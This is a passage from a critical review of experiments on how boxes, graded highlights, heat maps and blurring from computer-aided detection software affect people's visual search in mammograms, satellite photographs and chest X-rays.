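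Kunar and colleagues attribute their results to *over-reliance*, in which people come to depend on the aid instead of their own judgement. Such people would overlook cancers that the aid leaves unmarked and accept normal tissue that it marks. To test whether people accept marked normal tissue, the researchers needed a task that produced enough false alarms, so they had volunteers look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four harmless. The volunteers could then no longer rely on remembering one shape. At low prevalence, they reported a mass in 47% of the target-free images with a box and 32% of those without one. In a separate group that searched only at 50% prevalence, the figures were 11% and 7%.

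Those false alarms affect how to read the third row of the table, where the aid seems to have halved the cancers missed, from 20% to 10%. The share of target-free images in which volunteers reported a mass also rose, from 13% to about 36%, and d' calculated from these averages goes down slightly. People who say "present" so readily will also find more unmarked cancers, which probably explains why they missed fewer on images without a box than the unaided group did. Differences between groups also matter a great deal, since one group made about four times as many false alarms as the other with the same displays at 50% prevalence.

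A misplaced box could make people miss masses they would otherwise have found. The effect was clearest for the harmless masses, which were smoother and easier to see. In the separate group at 50% prevalence, people missed 4.4% of them on images with no box and 15.4% on images with the box elsewhere. Misplaced boxes could also cause decision errors, in which people found a mass but misclassified it. In the experiment that used both prevalences, volunteers correctly identified 60% of the cancers they found outside a box, compared with 72% of those inside one and 74% of those on images with no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed a mass must be harmless if the aid had marked something else.

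It is harder to show that the volunteers relied too much on the aid. At low prevalence, the unaided groups searched 1,000 images and the aided groups 5,000, so fatigue or habit could account for some of the difference. The task also differed from a radiologist's. Volunteers looking for the single rare cancer dismissed a normal mammogram in about 0.7 seconds, which is enough time for roughly three fixations. By the dimensions Kunar and colleagues report, the box enclosed more than a third of a typical image, so it narrowed the search much less than a tight circle would.

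### Directing the eyes without singling out a target

Li and colleagues separated a mark's ability to attract the eyes from the information it gives by putting the same yellow box around every T and L in the display. The boxes gave no reason to prefer one letter to another, and no target was left unmarked. In online experiments, the boxes reduced misses but slowed people down. Two other search aids failed: a yellow dot that appeared briefly at random positions, and a window that moved over the display in a spiral. Attracting the eyes to different parts of an image is evidently not enough if those parts contain nothing worth inspecting.

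Li and colleagues then repeated the test with eye tracking, using 24 letters on a noisy background and a target in half of the displays. Twenty students took part in each of two experiments. In both, the boxes reduced misses for the faintest targets but did not reliably change accuracy for clearer ones. People were no slower to find the faintest targets with boxes, but they took longer to find the clearer ones in the second experiment, where only a quarter of the displays had boxes.

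The gaze records suggest that the boxes helped by drawing people's eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped, rather than by improving how well people processed a letter once they looked at it. Faint letters need a closer look, so the distance between a letter and the nearest fixation should shrink as letters get fainter. With boxes, it kept shrinking. Without them, it grew again for the very faintest letters, apparently because people had not noticed them. When people missed a faint target in an unboxed display, they had usually not looked close to it. In boxed displays, most remaining misses were recognition errors, in which people looked near the target but moved on. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, draw the same conclusion from both experiments. However, fixations were shorter in boxed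 displays, which could mean that the boxes also made each letter quicker to judge.

Each display had 24 boxes and half the displays had a target, so only one box in 48 held a target. Marks can reduce misses even when about 98% of them are false, as long as people still inspect each one. But Li and colleagues knew where every letter was, whereas software for mammograms would first have to find all the places that could hold a cancer. Any cancer outside those places would again be an unmarked target.

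Moher and colleagues' results with inaccurate circles are further evidence that a mark can guide the eyes without doing much harm. People inspected the circled letter early, and when it was the target they reported it in 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds in the unaided group. They also found many more of the marked targets than people without marks did, and about as many of the unmarked ones. Raising the aid's accuracy from 25% to 75% added only five percentage points to the hit rate for marked targets, which could be chance, but lowered the rate for unmarked ones by 20 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from directing people's eyes, while how accurate they expected the aid to be seems to explain much of the harm.

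Expectation can't be the whole cause, though. Moher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a conspicuous item made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets, even though it was never the target and people had no reason to trust it. The researchers suggest that this item drew attention involuntarily, whereas starting with a circled letter is a reasonable strategy. They leave open how closely the two effects are related.

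Instructions have had limited success in reducing the errors that wrong marks cause. In the mammogram experiments of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about the aid's mistakes changed little. Telling people not to use the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when a mark was wrong, but when cancers were rarer it reduced only false alarms. Wrong marks still led to more errors under every set of instructions. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, suggests that people may be unable to ignore conspicuous marks that appear with the image, which is a reason to try showing the marks only after a first unaided search.

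## Graded highlights against boxes: the original experiments

Soft highlighting might make wrong marks easier to ignore, because marks are less conspicuous where the aid is less confident. Kneusel and Mozer tested it in seven online experiments. They expected it to work better than boxes because people might come to trust an imperfect classifier if they could see how confident it was about each place, and might find graded highlights easier to combine with their own search strategy.

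The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In the first four experiments, they looked for a handwritten 2 among other digits, with highlights from the simulated classifier described earlier. In the last three, they looked for a McDonald's restaurant in satellite photographs, with highlights from a real neural network.

| Experiment | Task | Completed, of those who enrolled | Scored trials per person in each condition |
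|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find ten 2s among 100 digits | 25 of 35 | 6 |
| 2 | Find one 2 among 49 or 100 digits | 37 of 56 | 30 |
| 3 | As in 1, soft against hard highlighting | 41 of 54 | 6 |
| 4 | Find any 2s (none, one or two) among 100 digits | 31 of 50 | 15 |
| 5 | Find the restaurant that every photograph contains | 84 of 289 | 15 |
| 6 | Find a restaurant if there is one, with a buzzer for wrong clicks | 90 of 155 | 12 |
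| 7 | As in 6, but with one answer per photograph | 90 of 130 | 12 |

### Digits in shades of grey

In the first experiment, each display was a ten-by-ten grid of digits on a pale blue background. The program shaded each digit according to the classifier's confidence in it, from white at 0, which was hard to see against the background, to black at 1. In the control condition, every digit was the same grey. Participants had 15 seconds to click on the ten 2s, each of which vanished when clicked.

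The classifiers ranged from one with a d' of 0, whose shading was random, to one with a d' of 9.24, which was almost perfect. Participants found targets faster with better classifiers throughout the trial. Even the weakest informative classifier, with a d' of 0.75, seemed to help. It gave targets an average confidence of 0.6 and other digits 0.4, so a randomly chosen target was darker than a randomly chosen other digit only about 71% of the time. Kneusel and Mozer had informally asked colleagues, who expected only the best classifiers to be useful.

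The evidence that such a weak classifier helps is patchy. Participants took about 7.4 seconds to find five targets with its highlighting, 7.5 with no highlighting and 7.7 with random shading, and these differences could be due to chance. They found eight targets reliably faster with the classifier's highlighting, in 10.7 seconds compared with 11.4 with none and 11.5 with random shading. Halfway through the trial they had found 54% of the targets, which was reliably more than the 49% without highlighting but not reliably more than the 51% with random shading. Kneusel and Mozer acknowledge that they searched through the data to find these comparisons, and they advise caution.

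Highlighting might speed up a search without guiding it, for example by making the display quicker to take in at the start. To test this, the second experiment varied the number of digits, with one target in each display. The time to find it, t, depends on the number of digits, s:

t = α + βs

Here β is the time that each extra digit adds, and α is the time that does not depend on display size. If highlights guide people past unlikely digits, β should fall. It was reliably lower with a classifier whose d' was 2.56 than with no highlighting. It was between those two values with a classifier whose d' was 1.05, but the difference from no highlighting could be due to chance (p = .067).

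The third experiment compared soft with hard highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer had tried circles and coloured backgrounds in pilot studies but decided to make the two kinds of display look alike. Under hard highlighting, digits with a confidence above 0.5 were black, and all others were the pale grey that soft highlighting used for a confidence of 0.2. The three classifiers were weak, with d' values of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25.

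Participants found more targets with soft highlighting (p = .003). After six and nine seconds, its advantage ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 standard deviations across the three classifiers, a small to medium effect by the usual convention. Hard highlighting was barely better than no highlighting, except perhaps with the best classifier.

This is the paper's cleanest test of the effect of grading, because both kinds of highlighting used the same scores to change the same property, the darkness of the digits. But the hard highlighting faded every digit that scored below the threshold, whereas a box leaves the rest of the image unchanged. With the weakest classifier, about 35% of targets scored below 0.5, so three or four of the ten 2s in a typical display were pale grey. Under soft highlighting, only about 9% of targets were that faint or fainter. Part of soft highlighting's advantage may therefore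 have come from keeping more targets visible.

In the first three experiments, participants knew how many targets each display contained, so they never had to decide whether any were left. In the fourth, a display held no targets, one or two, and participants pressed a button when they thought they had finished. The informative classifiers were stronger than before, with d' values from 1.69 to 5.77. When a display held targets, participants finished sooner with better classifiers. They also detected more of the targets in displays with two, but the differences in detection for single targets could be due to chance (p = .085). Highlighting did not reliably change how long participants took to stop searching displays with no targets.

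In this experiment, random shading seemed to make people miss more targets than no highlighting did, although Kneusel and Mozer describe soft highlighting here as an apparent "unqualified win". Random shading had no such effect in the first experiment. The difference may be because random shading makes about one target in ten almost white, and people who are free to stop searching may do so before they find it. A real classifier can also give a target a low score. With the weakest informative classifier in this experiment, a fifth of targets had a confidence below 0.5. The reported detection rates average over dark and faint targets, so they cannot show whether people became worse at finding the faint ones.

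### Restaurants in satellite photographs

The digits were separate and easy to recognise, but in a satellite photograph, buildings, roads and trees run into one another, and a restaurant seen from above looks much like other buildings. Kneusel and Mozer trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a patch 100 pixels square, large enough for a restaurant and part of its car park, contained at least part of a restaurant. They applied it to the patch around each pixel of a photograph 1,000 pixels square, except for a narrow border. Then they blurred the resulting map of scores, because a restaurant covers many pixels.

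For soft highlighting, each pixel of a grey photograph kept its original lightness and took on a red hue, with its score on this map setting the saturation from 0 (plain grey) to 1 (full red). Likely places therefore had a red tint, but the buildings remained visible. For hard highlighting, the program drew a red square, 100 pixels wide, around the highest score on the map. It then erased the scores in a slightly larger area, so that squares would not overlap, and repeated the procedure until no remaining score reached 0.5. Each photograph received between 2 and 15 squares.

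In the fifth experiment, every photograph contained one restaurant, and participants kept clicking until they found it. Each person did one block of trials in each of two conditions. Those who searched with soft and hard highlighting took 5.2 seconds with soft and 7.4 seconds with hard (p = .011). Those who searched with soft highlighting and with no highlighting took 5.4 seconds with it and 9.7 seconds without it.

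Participants' search times also followed the network's confidence more closely with soft highlighting. The correlation between search time and the network's score at the restaurant's location was −0.43 with soft highlighting, −0.25 with squares and −0.09 with no highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer take this as a sign that the tint conveyed the network's confidence. The weak correlation without highlighting suggests that the restaurants the network scored low were not much harder than others for people to find unaided. If so, the network and the participants had partly different weaknesses, which is when theory predicts an aid will help most.

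The sixth experiment added some photographs that had no restaurant in them, and a button for saying so. Each person saw 12 photographs in each condition, eight with a restaurant and four without. A wrong click set off a buzzer, but the person could keep searching. The seventh experiment used the same design without the buzzer. Participants marked at most one place, submitted their answer and only then learned whether it was right.

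| | No highlighting | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 5: wrong clicks per photograph | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Experiment 6: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Experiment 6: time to reject an empty photograph | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Experiment 7: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Experiment 7: d', pooled over participants | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

Soft highlighting led to more detections than squares in both experiments (p = .004 and p = .039). Detection rates were much lower in the seventh experiment than in the sixth, probably because of the buzzer in the sixth. People could click on each red place in turn until the buzzer stayed silent, so they had not always recognised the restaurants they "found". The seventh experiment is closer to real screening, where nobody corrects a radiologist halfway through an image.

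It is also the only satellite experiment that measured false alarms. Kneusel and Mozer report that participants picked a place in an empty photograph more often with either kind of highlighting than with none, and that the two kinds did not differ reliably. These results do not fit the reported d' values. With soft highlighting, hits rose from 18% to 34%, which would add 0.50 to d' if false alarms stayed the same and less if they increased, but the pooled d' rose by 0.80. With squares, the rise in hits can add at most 0.36, but the reported gain is 0.59. At least one of the reported results must therefore be wrong.

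The discrepancy affects the claim that people and network together did better than either alone. The network's d' was 2.19 when its threshold was set to match people's false-alarm rate and 1.97 when it was set to match their hit rate. By the reported values, people with either kind of highlighting clearly outperformed the network. But if highlighting did raise false alarms, and the other figures are right, their d' was below 2.40 with soft highlighting and below 2.26 with squares, so their advantage over the network alone could be small or absent.

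The comparison between soft and hard highlighting is also uncertain because its significance depends on how d' was calculated. To test the difference properly, Kneusel and Mozer needed a d' for each person, but someone who sees only four empty photographs in a condition may well make no false alarms, which makes d' infinite. They avoided this by adding imaginary trials to everyone's results, one for each possible answer. The average d' was 2.60 with soft highlighting and 2.45 with hard, just short of the usual standard for significance (p = .057). Another method of choosing the number of imaginary trials gave p = .045. They call the advantage of soft highlighting marginal and suspect that the experiment had too few trials per person.

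### Targets that the network scored low

To test whether highlighting made people miss more unmarked targets, Kneusel and Mozer divided the restaurants in the sixth experiment by whether the network's score was above or below 0.5. People found more of the restaurants scoring below 0.5 with soft highlighting than with squares (p = .003) or no highlighting (p = .018). Squares did not reliably reduce the number found compared with no highlighting (p = .54). In the seventh experiment, soft highlighting again appeared to help regardless of the network's score. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that soft highlighting might avoid the usual trade-off between finding marked and unmarked targets.

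But a restaurant with a score of 0.4 gets no square, whereas soft highlighting still gives it a visible tint, so the people who found it with soft highlighting may have been responding to a weak mark. This is an advantage of grading, because a target that narrowly misses the threshold keeps some of its prominence. To find out whether soft highlighting also protects targets that the network overlooks completely, researchers would have to look separately at targets with scores near zero, which stay grey while other places turn red.

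The evidence that squares did not impair performance is also weak. About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, so each person saw only about two of these in each condition, and some people saw none. A moderate impairment could easily go undetected.

The squares were also wrong so often that people had little reason to rely on them. Two-thirds of the photographs contained a restaurant, and the network scored about three-quarters of those restaurants above 0.5. Photographs had six squares on average, so only about one square in twelve enclosed a restaurant, assuming that photographs without restaurants had as many squares as the others. The inaccurate circles in Moher and colleagues' letter searches likewise did little harm. A more demanding test of soft highlighting would use an aid that people have learned to trust.

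Soft highlighting may also have helped by making people search for longer, since people who keep looking tend to find more. In the sixth experiment, people took 11.3 seconds to reject an empty photograph with soft highlighting and 9.4 seconds without it. The tint has no clear boundary, so it is harder to know when you have checked all of it than with a set of squares, and people may look again at faint patches of red. This would be the opposite of the effect of accurate circles, which led people to quit early. When targets are rare, the extra time adds up. Over 1,000 images, nearly all of them empty, 1.9 extra seconds each would add about half an hour. Kneusel and Mozer say it is unclear how to weigh this time against the faster and more accurate detection of restaurants that were there.

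### Other explanations for the soft advantage

In the satellite experiments, the two kinds of highlighting differed in more than whether they were graded. The squares were thin, sharp-edged outlines around areas of fixed size. The soft highlight coloured the restaurant itself and could cover an area of any size or shape. It also left the least likely parts of the photograph grey, which may have helped people rule them out. The procedure for drawing squares may also have mattered, because a restaurant just outside one square could not have its own.

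A control with a uniform red tint wherever the score passed 0.5 would have separated these effects. If people did as well with it as with the graded tint, the advantage would come from colouring an area instead of outlining it. The digit experiments had a control of this kind, and people did better with the graded version. But they used weak simulated classifiers and digits that were easy to recognise, so the result may not hold for satellite photographs.

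The instructions also differed, at least in the fifth experiment. Participants in both highlighted conditions read that the computer was not perfect, but only those who would see squares also read that "the actual restaurant may be outside any of the boxes". This warning may have made them rely less on the squares, which would tend to reduce the benefit of correct squares.

That experiment also lost most of its participants. Of the 289 who enrolled, 100 quit and the software rejected 105 for switching away from the browser window. The remaining 84 were probably more patient than average. Each person served as their own control, so this alone doesn't invalidate the comparisons, but it could distort them if one condition caused more dropouts than another. For example, if people who struggled without highlighting were especially likely to quit, the measured benefit of highlighting would be too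 small. The sixth and seventh experiments kept more of their participants and mixed the three conditions together, which makes this distortion less likely.

Anyone who can read is practised at recognising digits, but hardly anyone has practised finding restaurants from above, and novices have the most to gain from a hint. Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much professional image analysts would benefit. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) gives reason to expect a difference between skilled and unskilled searchers. In that study, 120 people looked for armed figures in outdoor scenes, sometimes with coloured boxes from a neural network. The boxes reduced false alarms among both good and poor searchers, but shortened viewing times mainly for the poor ones, who still did no better than the network alone. The study did not include graded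 highlights, so it cannot show whether skilled searchers would use them better.

### Graded rings around coloured dots

The experiments of Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe avoid several of these problems because their displays were simple. Each display had six clusters of coloured dots arranged in a circle. The dots in a target cluster tended towards red and those in the other clusters towards blue-green, with enough overlap to make the judgement hard. The simulated aid used evidence about each cluster that was independent of the colours people could see and equally informative, with a d' of 2.5.

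In the all-or-none condition, the aid put a grey ring around each cluster whose score passed a threshold. This marked 90% of the targets and 10% of the other clusters. In the graded condition, every cluster had a ring, and its colour ranged from grey for an unlikely target to turquoise for a likely one. Observers clicked on the cluster that looked most like a target and then rated, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that it was one. The researchers calculated the AUC from these ratings.

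The first experiment tested 15 people, but the researchers excluded one who had reported a target in nearly every display. Half of the displays contained a target. The AUC was higher with graded rings than with all-or-none rings (p = .017), and people took no longer to answer. They also did better with graded rings and coloured dots together than with either alone, so they must have used both sources of evidence.

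The second experiment, with 12 people, found a weaker advantage for graded rings. It compared them with two all-or-none aids of equal quality. The lenient aid marked 95% of targets and 20% of other clusters, and the strict one marked 80% and 5%. Graded rings gave a higher AUC than the lenient aid (p < .03), but their advantage over the strict one could be due to chance (p = .10). Graded rings also did better than the average of the two all-or-none aids (p = .04).

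They also ran every condition with targets in 50% and in 10% of displays. The AUC did not change reliably with prevalence, and neither did the advantage of graded rings. People still missed more targets when targets were rare, whichever kind of ring they had, so graded rings did not obviously reduce this low-prevalence effect.

Whether the all-or-none aid was lenient or strict also made no difference to the AUC. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe took this as evidence against the idea that the share of correct marks strongly affects how people use an aid. However, their figures for that share count only one item in each display. At 50% prevalence, 100 displays contain 50 targets and 550 other clusters, because a display with a target has five others and a display without one has six. The lenient aid therefore makes an average of 47.5 correct marks and 110 false ones. The researchers counted only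 10 false marks, by taking 20% of the 50 displays without a target.

| Aid and prevalence | Correct marks, as the researchers calculated them | Correct marks, counting all six clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, 50% | 83% | 30% |
| Strict, 50% | 94% | 59% |
| Lenient, 10% | 35% | 7% |
| Strict, 10% | 64% | 21% |

The correction makes the marks much less reliable than the researchers thought, but the strict aid's marks are still two to three times as likely to be right as the lenient aid's. Their argument has a different weakness, because similar AUCs don't prove that people ignored how often the marks were right. The AUC could stay the same even if people trusted one aid more and said "target" more readily. The two aids also discriminated equally well, since the strict one's fewer false marks offset its missed targets. With only 12 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest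 difference.

The third experiment tested whether grading helps by showing which items are likely targets or by showing which ones can be ruled out. It added a condition in which the aid graded only the clusters above its threshold. The experiment also replaced the rings with an asterisk beside each cluster, coloured from black to blue according to the score. In the new condition, clusters below the threshold had white asterisks. Fifteen people took part, and half of the displays contained targets.

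Full grading again gave a higher AUC than all-or-none marks (p = .02), and so did grading only above the threshold (p = .036). The AUC for full grading was only about 0.01 higher than for the thresholded version, which could be chance. So most of the benefit seems to come from distinguishing strong marks from weak ones. Designers may therefore not need to colour a whole mammogram and could instead mark a few places with varying strength. However, a target just below the threshold would get no mark, whereas the full tint in the satellite photographs would have left it partly visible.

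These results also show that people can use a graded mark to judge an item, as well as to decide where to look. With only six clusters, an observer could inspect them all, and in the thresholded condition the aid marked an average of one per display. When there is only one mark, its strength cannot help an observer choose which mark to inspect first, but it does indicate how seriously to take that one. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot-judgement experiments, by contrast, people seemed to ignore a number that gave the strength of the aid's evidence. The form of the signal may explain the difference, since a shade beside the item is easier to take in than a figure such as 2.14. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe had also shown that people could use their colour code by itself, in a condition where the dots had no colour.

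Kneusel and Mozer suspect that changing the image itself works better than adding rings or asterisks, because the visual system is good at combining prominence with knowledge of the target. Neither group compared the two methods, and their experiments differ too much for a comparison between them to show which is better. Kneusel and Mozer tried to make prominence rise in proportion to confidence, but they point out that it need not. When targets are rare, for instance, a designer might keep all but the highest-scoring regions nearly grey, which would reduce false highlights but make the display more like one with a threshold.

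Even an ideal observer would gain only moderately from grading in the dot task. By the formulas given earlier, someone who reads the colours perfectly has a d' of 2.5 for each cluster without an aid, about 3.3 with the all-or-none aid and about 3.5 with the graded one. Most of the improvement comes from having any second source of evidence. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe call the benefit they found modest and doubt that graded marks alone would make such software clearly valuable in the clinic, although a small improvement could matter across thousands of patients. They expect the large number of false marks in screening to be a much greater obstacle than the form of the marks.

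## Later tests of glows, blurring and graded marks

Later researchers have used "soft highlighting" to mean two things. In Kneusel and Mozer's sense, the strength of the mark shows how confident the aid is. In a looser sense, it means any mark less conspicuous than a box, such as a glow that looks the same around every suspicious object. Such a glow might leave people more attention for the rest of a scene, but it gives them no more information than a box would. A test of one kind of highlighting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

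### A glow that carries no confidence

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, compared a glow with a box and analysed data from 40 active-duty soldiers. Each soldier wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded a checkpoint while a figure in camouflage walked towards it among civilians. The soldier had to judge from the uniform whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and some uniforms were almost even blends of the friendly and enemy patterns. A yellow box surrounded the figure in one block of 24 trials, a yellow glow surrounded it in another, and a third block had no marks. The aid also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians, so three or four false marks were usually in view. Neither the box nor the glow showed how sure the aid was.

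The marks didn't reliably change how soon the soldiers first looked at the figure, or clearly change how often they misjudged it. On average, the soldiers decided when the figure was 27.3 metres away with the glow, 27.7 metres with no mark and 25 metres with the box. They decided just as early with no mark as with the glow, so it seems that the box slowed them down slightly and the glow had no effect. Gardony and colleagues instead take the gap between glow and box as a sign of faster decisions with the glow.

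A second task tested whether the marks drew attention away from everything else. The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. They reported 87.5% of these civilians, and the marks had no clear overall effect. In half the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, which is when a distracting mark should do most harm. With the glow, soldiers reported 81% of the civilians who appeared this way and 90% of the others. The gap was smaller and not statistically reliable in the other two conditions. This hints that the glow held attention more than the box did, although it was meant to hold it less, but the statistical evidence is borderline (p = .05).

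The soldiers rated their frustration at 45 with the glow, 38 with the box and 36 without marks, and only the difference between the glow and no marks was reliable. Several complained of sore eyes. The program drew the glow with a grain of random dots to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and Gardony and colleagues suspect that this made it flicker. Flicker might also explain why soldiers with the glow spent more of their time looking at roads, buildings and sky. The soldiers may therefore have disliked this particular glow rather than soft marks in general.

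The search was also too short for any mark to improve it much. The figure always emerged from one of four places, and soldiers usually looked at it within a second. In the headset experiment of Warden, Wickens and colleagues, by contrast, people had to find one object among 48 in a room.

### Blurring the surroundings

A display can also make a target stand out by blurring everything around it. Boursier (2026), in *Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search*, compared this method with boxes. Twenty people looked for targets in aerial images, first unaided and then with the aid. Boxes and blurring worked equally well in simple scenes, but in very cluttered ones, blurring led to faster responses and lower ratings of mental workload. This makes sense because a box leaves all the clutter in place. The finding concerns how conspicuous the target is, since a uniform blur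 doesn't show how confident the aid is.

Missed targets matter as well as response speed. A box leaves the rest of the image intact, so a careful searcher can still find a target that the aid failed to mark. Blurring removes the detail needed to do this, and ignoring the aid doesn't restore it unless the blur can be switched off. Kneusel and Mozer's red tint avoided this problem by keeping the original lightness of every pixel. A fair test of blurring would therefore measure how much the aid harms detection of unmarked targets in the blurred part of the image.

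The preregistered maritime experiment in *Analysis Report* compared blurring with boxes and text alerts in simulated searches at sea, with 120 participants. Half of the design used colour displays and half used monochrome ones, which remain common in older surveillance systems and can show a blur but not a red tint. Participants also searched without the aid before and after using it, so the experiment can show whether people search worse once they lose it. But its six separate groups would have about 20 people each if they were equal in size, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations.

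Even a correctly placed box can make a target harder to recognise, because its outline adds an edge close to the target. This interference from nearby edges is called *crowding*. Experimenters tested it with wildlife-camera photographs, in which people classified possible animals that software had located. Padding, which leaves a margin between the animal and the outline, improved performance when the animals were hard to see. Coloured outlines and blurring outside the box both directed attention effectively. The squares in the satellite experiments may also have caused some crowding, since they were not much larger than a restaurant.

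Padding can't make up for a poor detector. *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife* (Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues, 2023) found that boxes could make labelling wildlife photographs more efficient, but whether they helped or hindered depended on how well the software performed.

### Prompts whose size shows confidence

Mammography software had graded marks years before the experiments with tinted photographs. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied a system that put an asterisk on a possible mass and a triangle on possible calcifications (small calcium deposits). It used larger symbols for places it rated more suspicious. Eight experienced readers used the software, with one reader examining each woman's films. The reader noted any abnormalities before looking at the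 prompts. The outcome was whether the reader decided to recall the woman for further tests, although nobody acted on these decisions because the films were several years old.

The table shows how often they chose recall. The cancers are those with a prompt in the right place, and some were discovered only years after the films were taken.

| | Small prompt | Large prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked as a mass | 71% of 24 | 94% of 52 |
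| Cancer, marked as calcifications only | 79% of 14 | 68% of 19 |
| No cancer, marked as a mass | 5% of 275 | 10% of 197 |
| No cancer, marked as calcifications only | 3% of 72 | 45% of 11 |

Readers recalled women more often when the prompts were large, except where the prompt marked a cancer as calcifications. But the software put its largest prompts on the places with the strongest signs of disease, and readers would have recalled many of those women anyway. Gilbert and colleagues would have needed to show the same prompts at one fixed size to find out whether size influenced readers. If size did influence them, it also did harm, because the recall rate for healthy women with mass prompts doubled when the prompts were large.

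The size of a mass prompt was not very informative. About 68% of the mass prompts on cancers were large, compared with 42% of those in healthy women, so a large prompt should multiply the odds of cancer by only about 1.6, and a small one should roughly halve them. For calcifications the figures were 58% and 13%, so a large triangle should multiply the odds by more than four, though these figures come from a small number of prompts. If readers had followed prompt size closely, it should have affected their decisions about calcifications most, but among the cancers it had no visible effect on those decisions. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers recall suspicious calcifications whatever the size of the prompt, because harmless and malignant ones look so alike.

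### Outlines, colours and numbers on chest X-rays

Newer medical software often shows its confidence as a colour, a number or both. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared three displays of the same results on 249 chest X-rays from an emergency department. One drew an outline around each abnormality with a confidence score beside it. Another covered the abnormality with a heat map, coloured from blue for low confidence to red for high. The third combined the two. Five trainee radiologists read every X-ray with every display, at least a month apart.

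| | Outline and number | Heat map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays correctly identified | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Individual abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

The trainees correctly cleared about 89% of normal X-rays with every display, so the extra detections didn't come from reporting abnormalities more readily. With the combined display, each reader detected about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays than with the outline. This advantage is small, but the evidence for it is fairly strong (p = .007 for X-rays and p = .004 for abnormalities). The heat map alone beat the outline only on individual abnormalities, and the evidence for that was weaker (p = .043).

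All three displays showed the software's confidence, so these results concern how to show it, not whether to. They fit the suspicion that people use a colour more easily than a number, since participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments seemed to ignore the number. But the heat map was also more conspicuous than a thin outline, and this alone could have drawn the trainees to more abnormalities. Hong and colleagues also warn that a reader may dismiss a blue area, even though the software's score is an unreliable guide to the probability of disease. The software alone identified 84.6% of the abnormal X-rays, so the trainees must have rejected many of its correct marks in every condition.

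Tang, Lai and colleagues got a less favourable result for detailed displays in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (2023). Ten radiologists, eight of them fully qualified, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Their AUC was 0.82 without the AI software and 0.87 when it gave its findings only as text. The AUC was 0.77 when the software added a confidence score to the text and 0.80 when it added both a score and a coloured overlay, but neither result differed reliably from working unaided.

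The 0.05 rise with text alone was clear (p < .001), but the 0.05 drop with the score could be chance (p = .46). Performance with the score must have varied much more between readers or cases, so the study can't rule out that the score harmed performance. The radiologists also had only 25 seconds per X-ray, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge may have been too little time to use a complex display. The score and overlay appeared only when the software reported a finding, so they didn't show how doubtful a negative result was.

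Radiologists' preferences don't establish which display works best. Eight of the ten radiologists in Tang and colleagues' study liked the fullest display best, although they did better with plain text. Three of the five trainees in Hong and colleagues' study also preferred the fullest display, but the group rated it the most tiring to look at. Preferences also differ between professions. In the *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heat map, while 69% of radiologists preferred a grey one.

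Even a plain box can make a wrong AI verdict less harmful, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, alongside invented AI verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal". In one condition, a box also marked the suspicious area on every "abnormal" image. The verdict was "normal" for four of the cancers. The five radiologists in the analysis missed these four 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% with the verdict alone and 20.7% in the condition with boxes.

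None of those four images had a box on it, so any difference must have come from the boxes on other images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could then put into images that the software had cleared. But four images and five readers give only 20 readings per condition, and the boxes always came in the final session, when the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times. The rise in misses from 2.7% to 20.7% on the same four cancers is a more direct measure of the harm to detection of unmarked targets.

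### Heat maps that explain a verdict

Hong and colleagues' heat map showed the software's confidence in each abnormality. Many other medical heat maps look similar but are *saliency maps*, which show what influenced a classifier's output for the whole image. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, for example, the map highlighted the areas that most influenced the software's diagnosis. The software made one wrong diagnosis with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

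One simple way to make a saliency map is to cover each part of the image in turn and measure how far the classifier's score falls:

influence of a region = score for the whole image − score with that region covered

Suppose that an X-ray contains two obvious tumours and the classifier gives it a score of 0.98. With the left tumour covered, the other one still keeps the score at 0.96. With the right one covered, it is 0.95. Each tumour therefore has an influence of only 0.02 or 0.03, although each is almost certainly a tumour. A map of target probability would show both at full strength. (The numbers are invented, and other methods of calculating influence behave differently.)

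A saliency map can also highlight an area that contains no target. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to stand, so a classifier may learn to associate the word "portable" on an X-ray with disease. The map would correctly highlight the word, because it raised the score, but there is no tumour there. Many programs also stretch the colours so that the most influential area is always red, even if the classifier rates the whole image as probably normal. Red then shows only that an area was more influential than the rest of that image, so a searcher can't compare it with red on another image.

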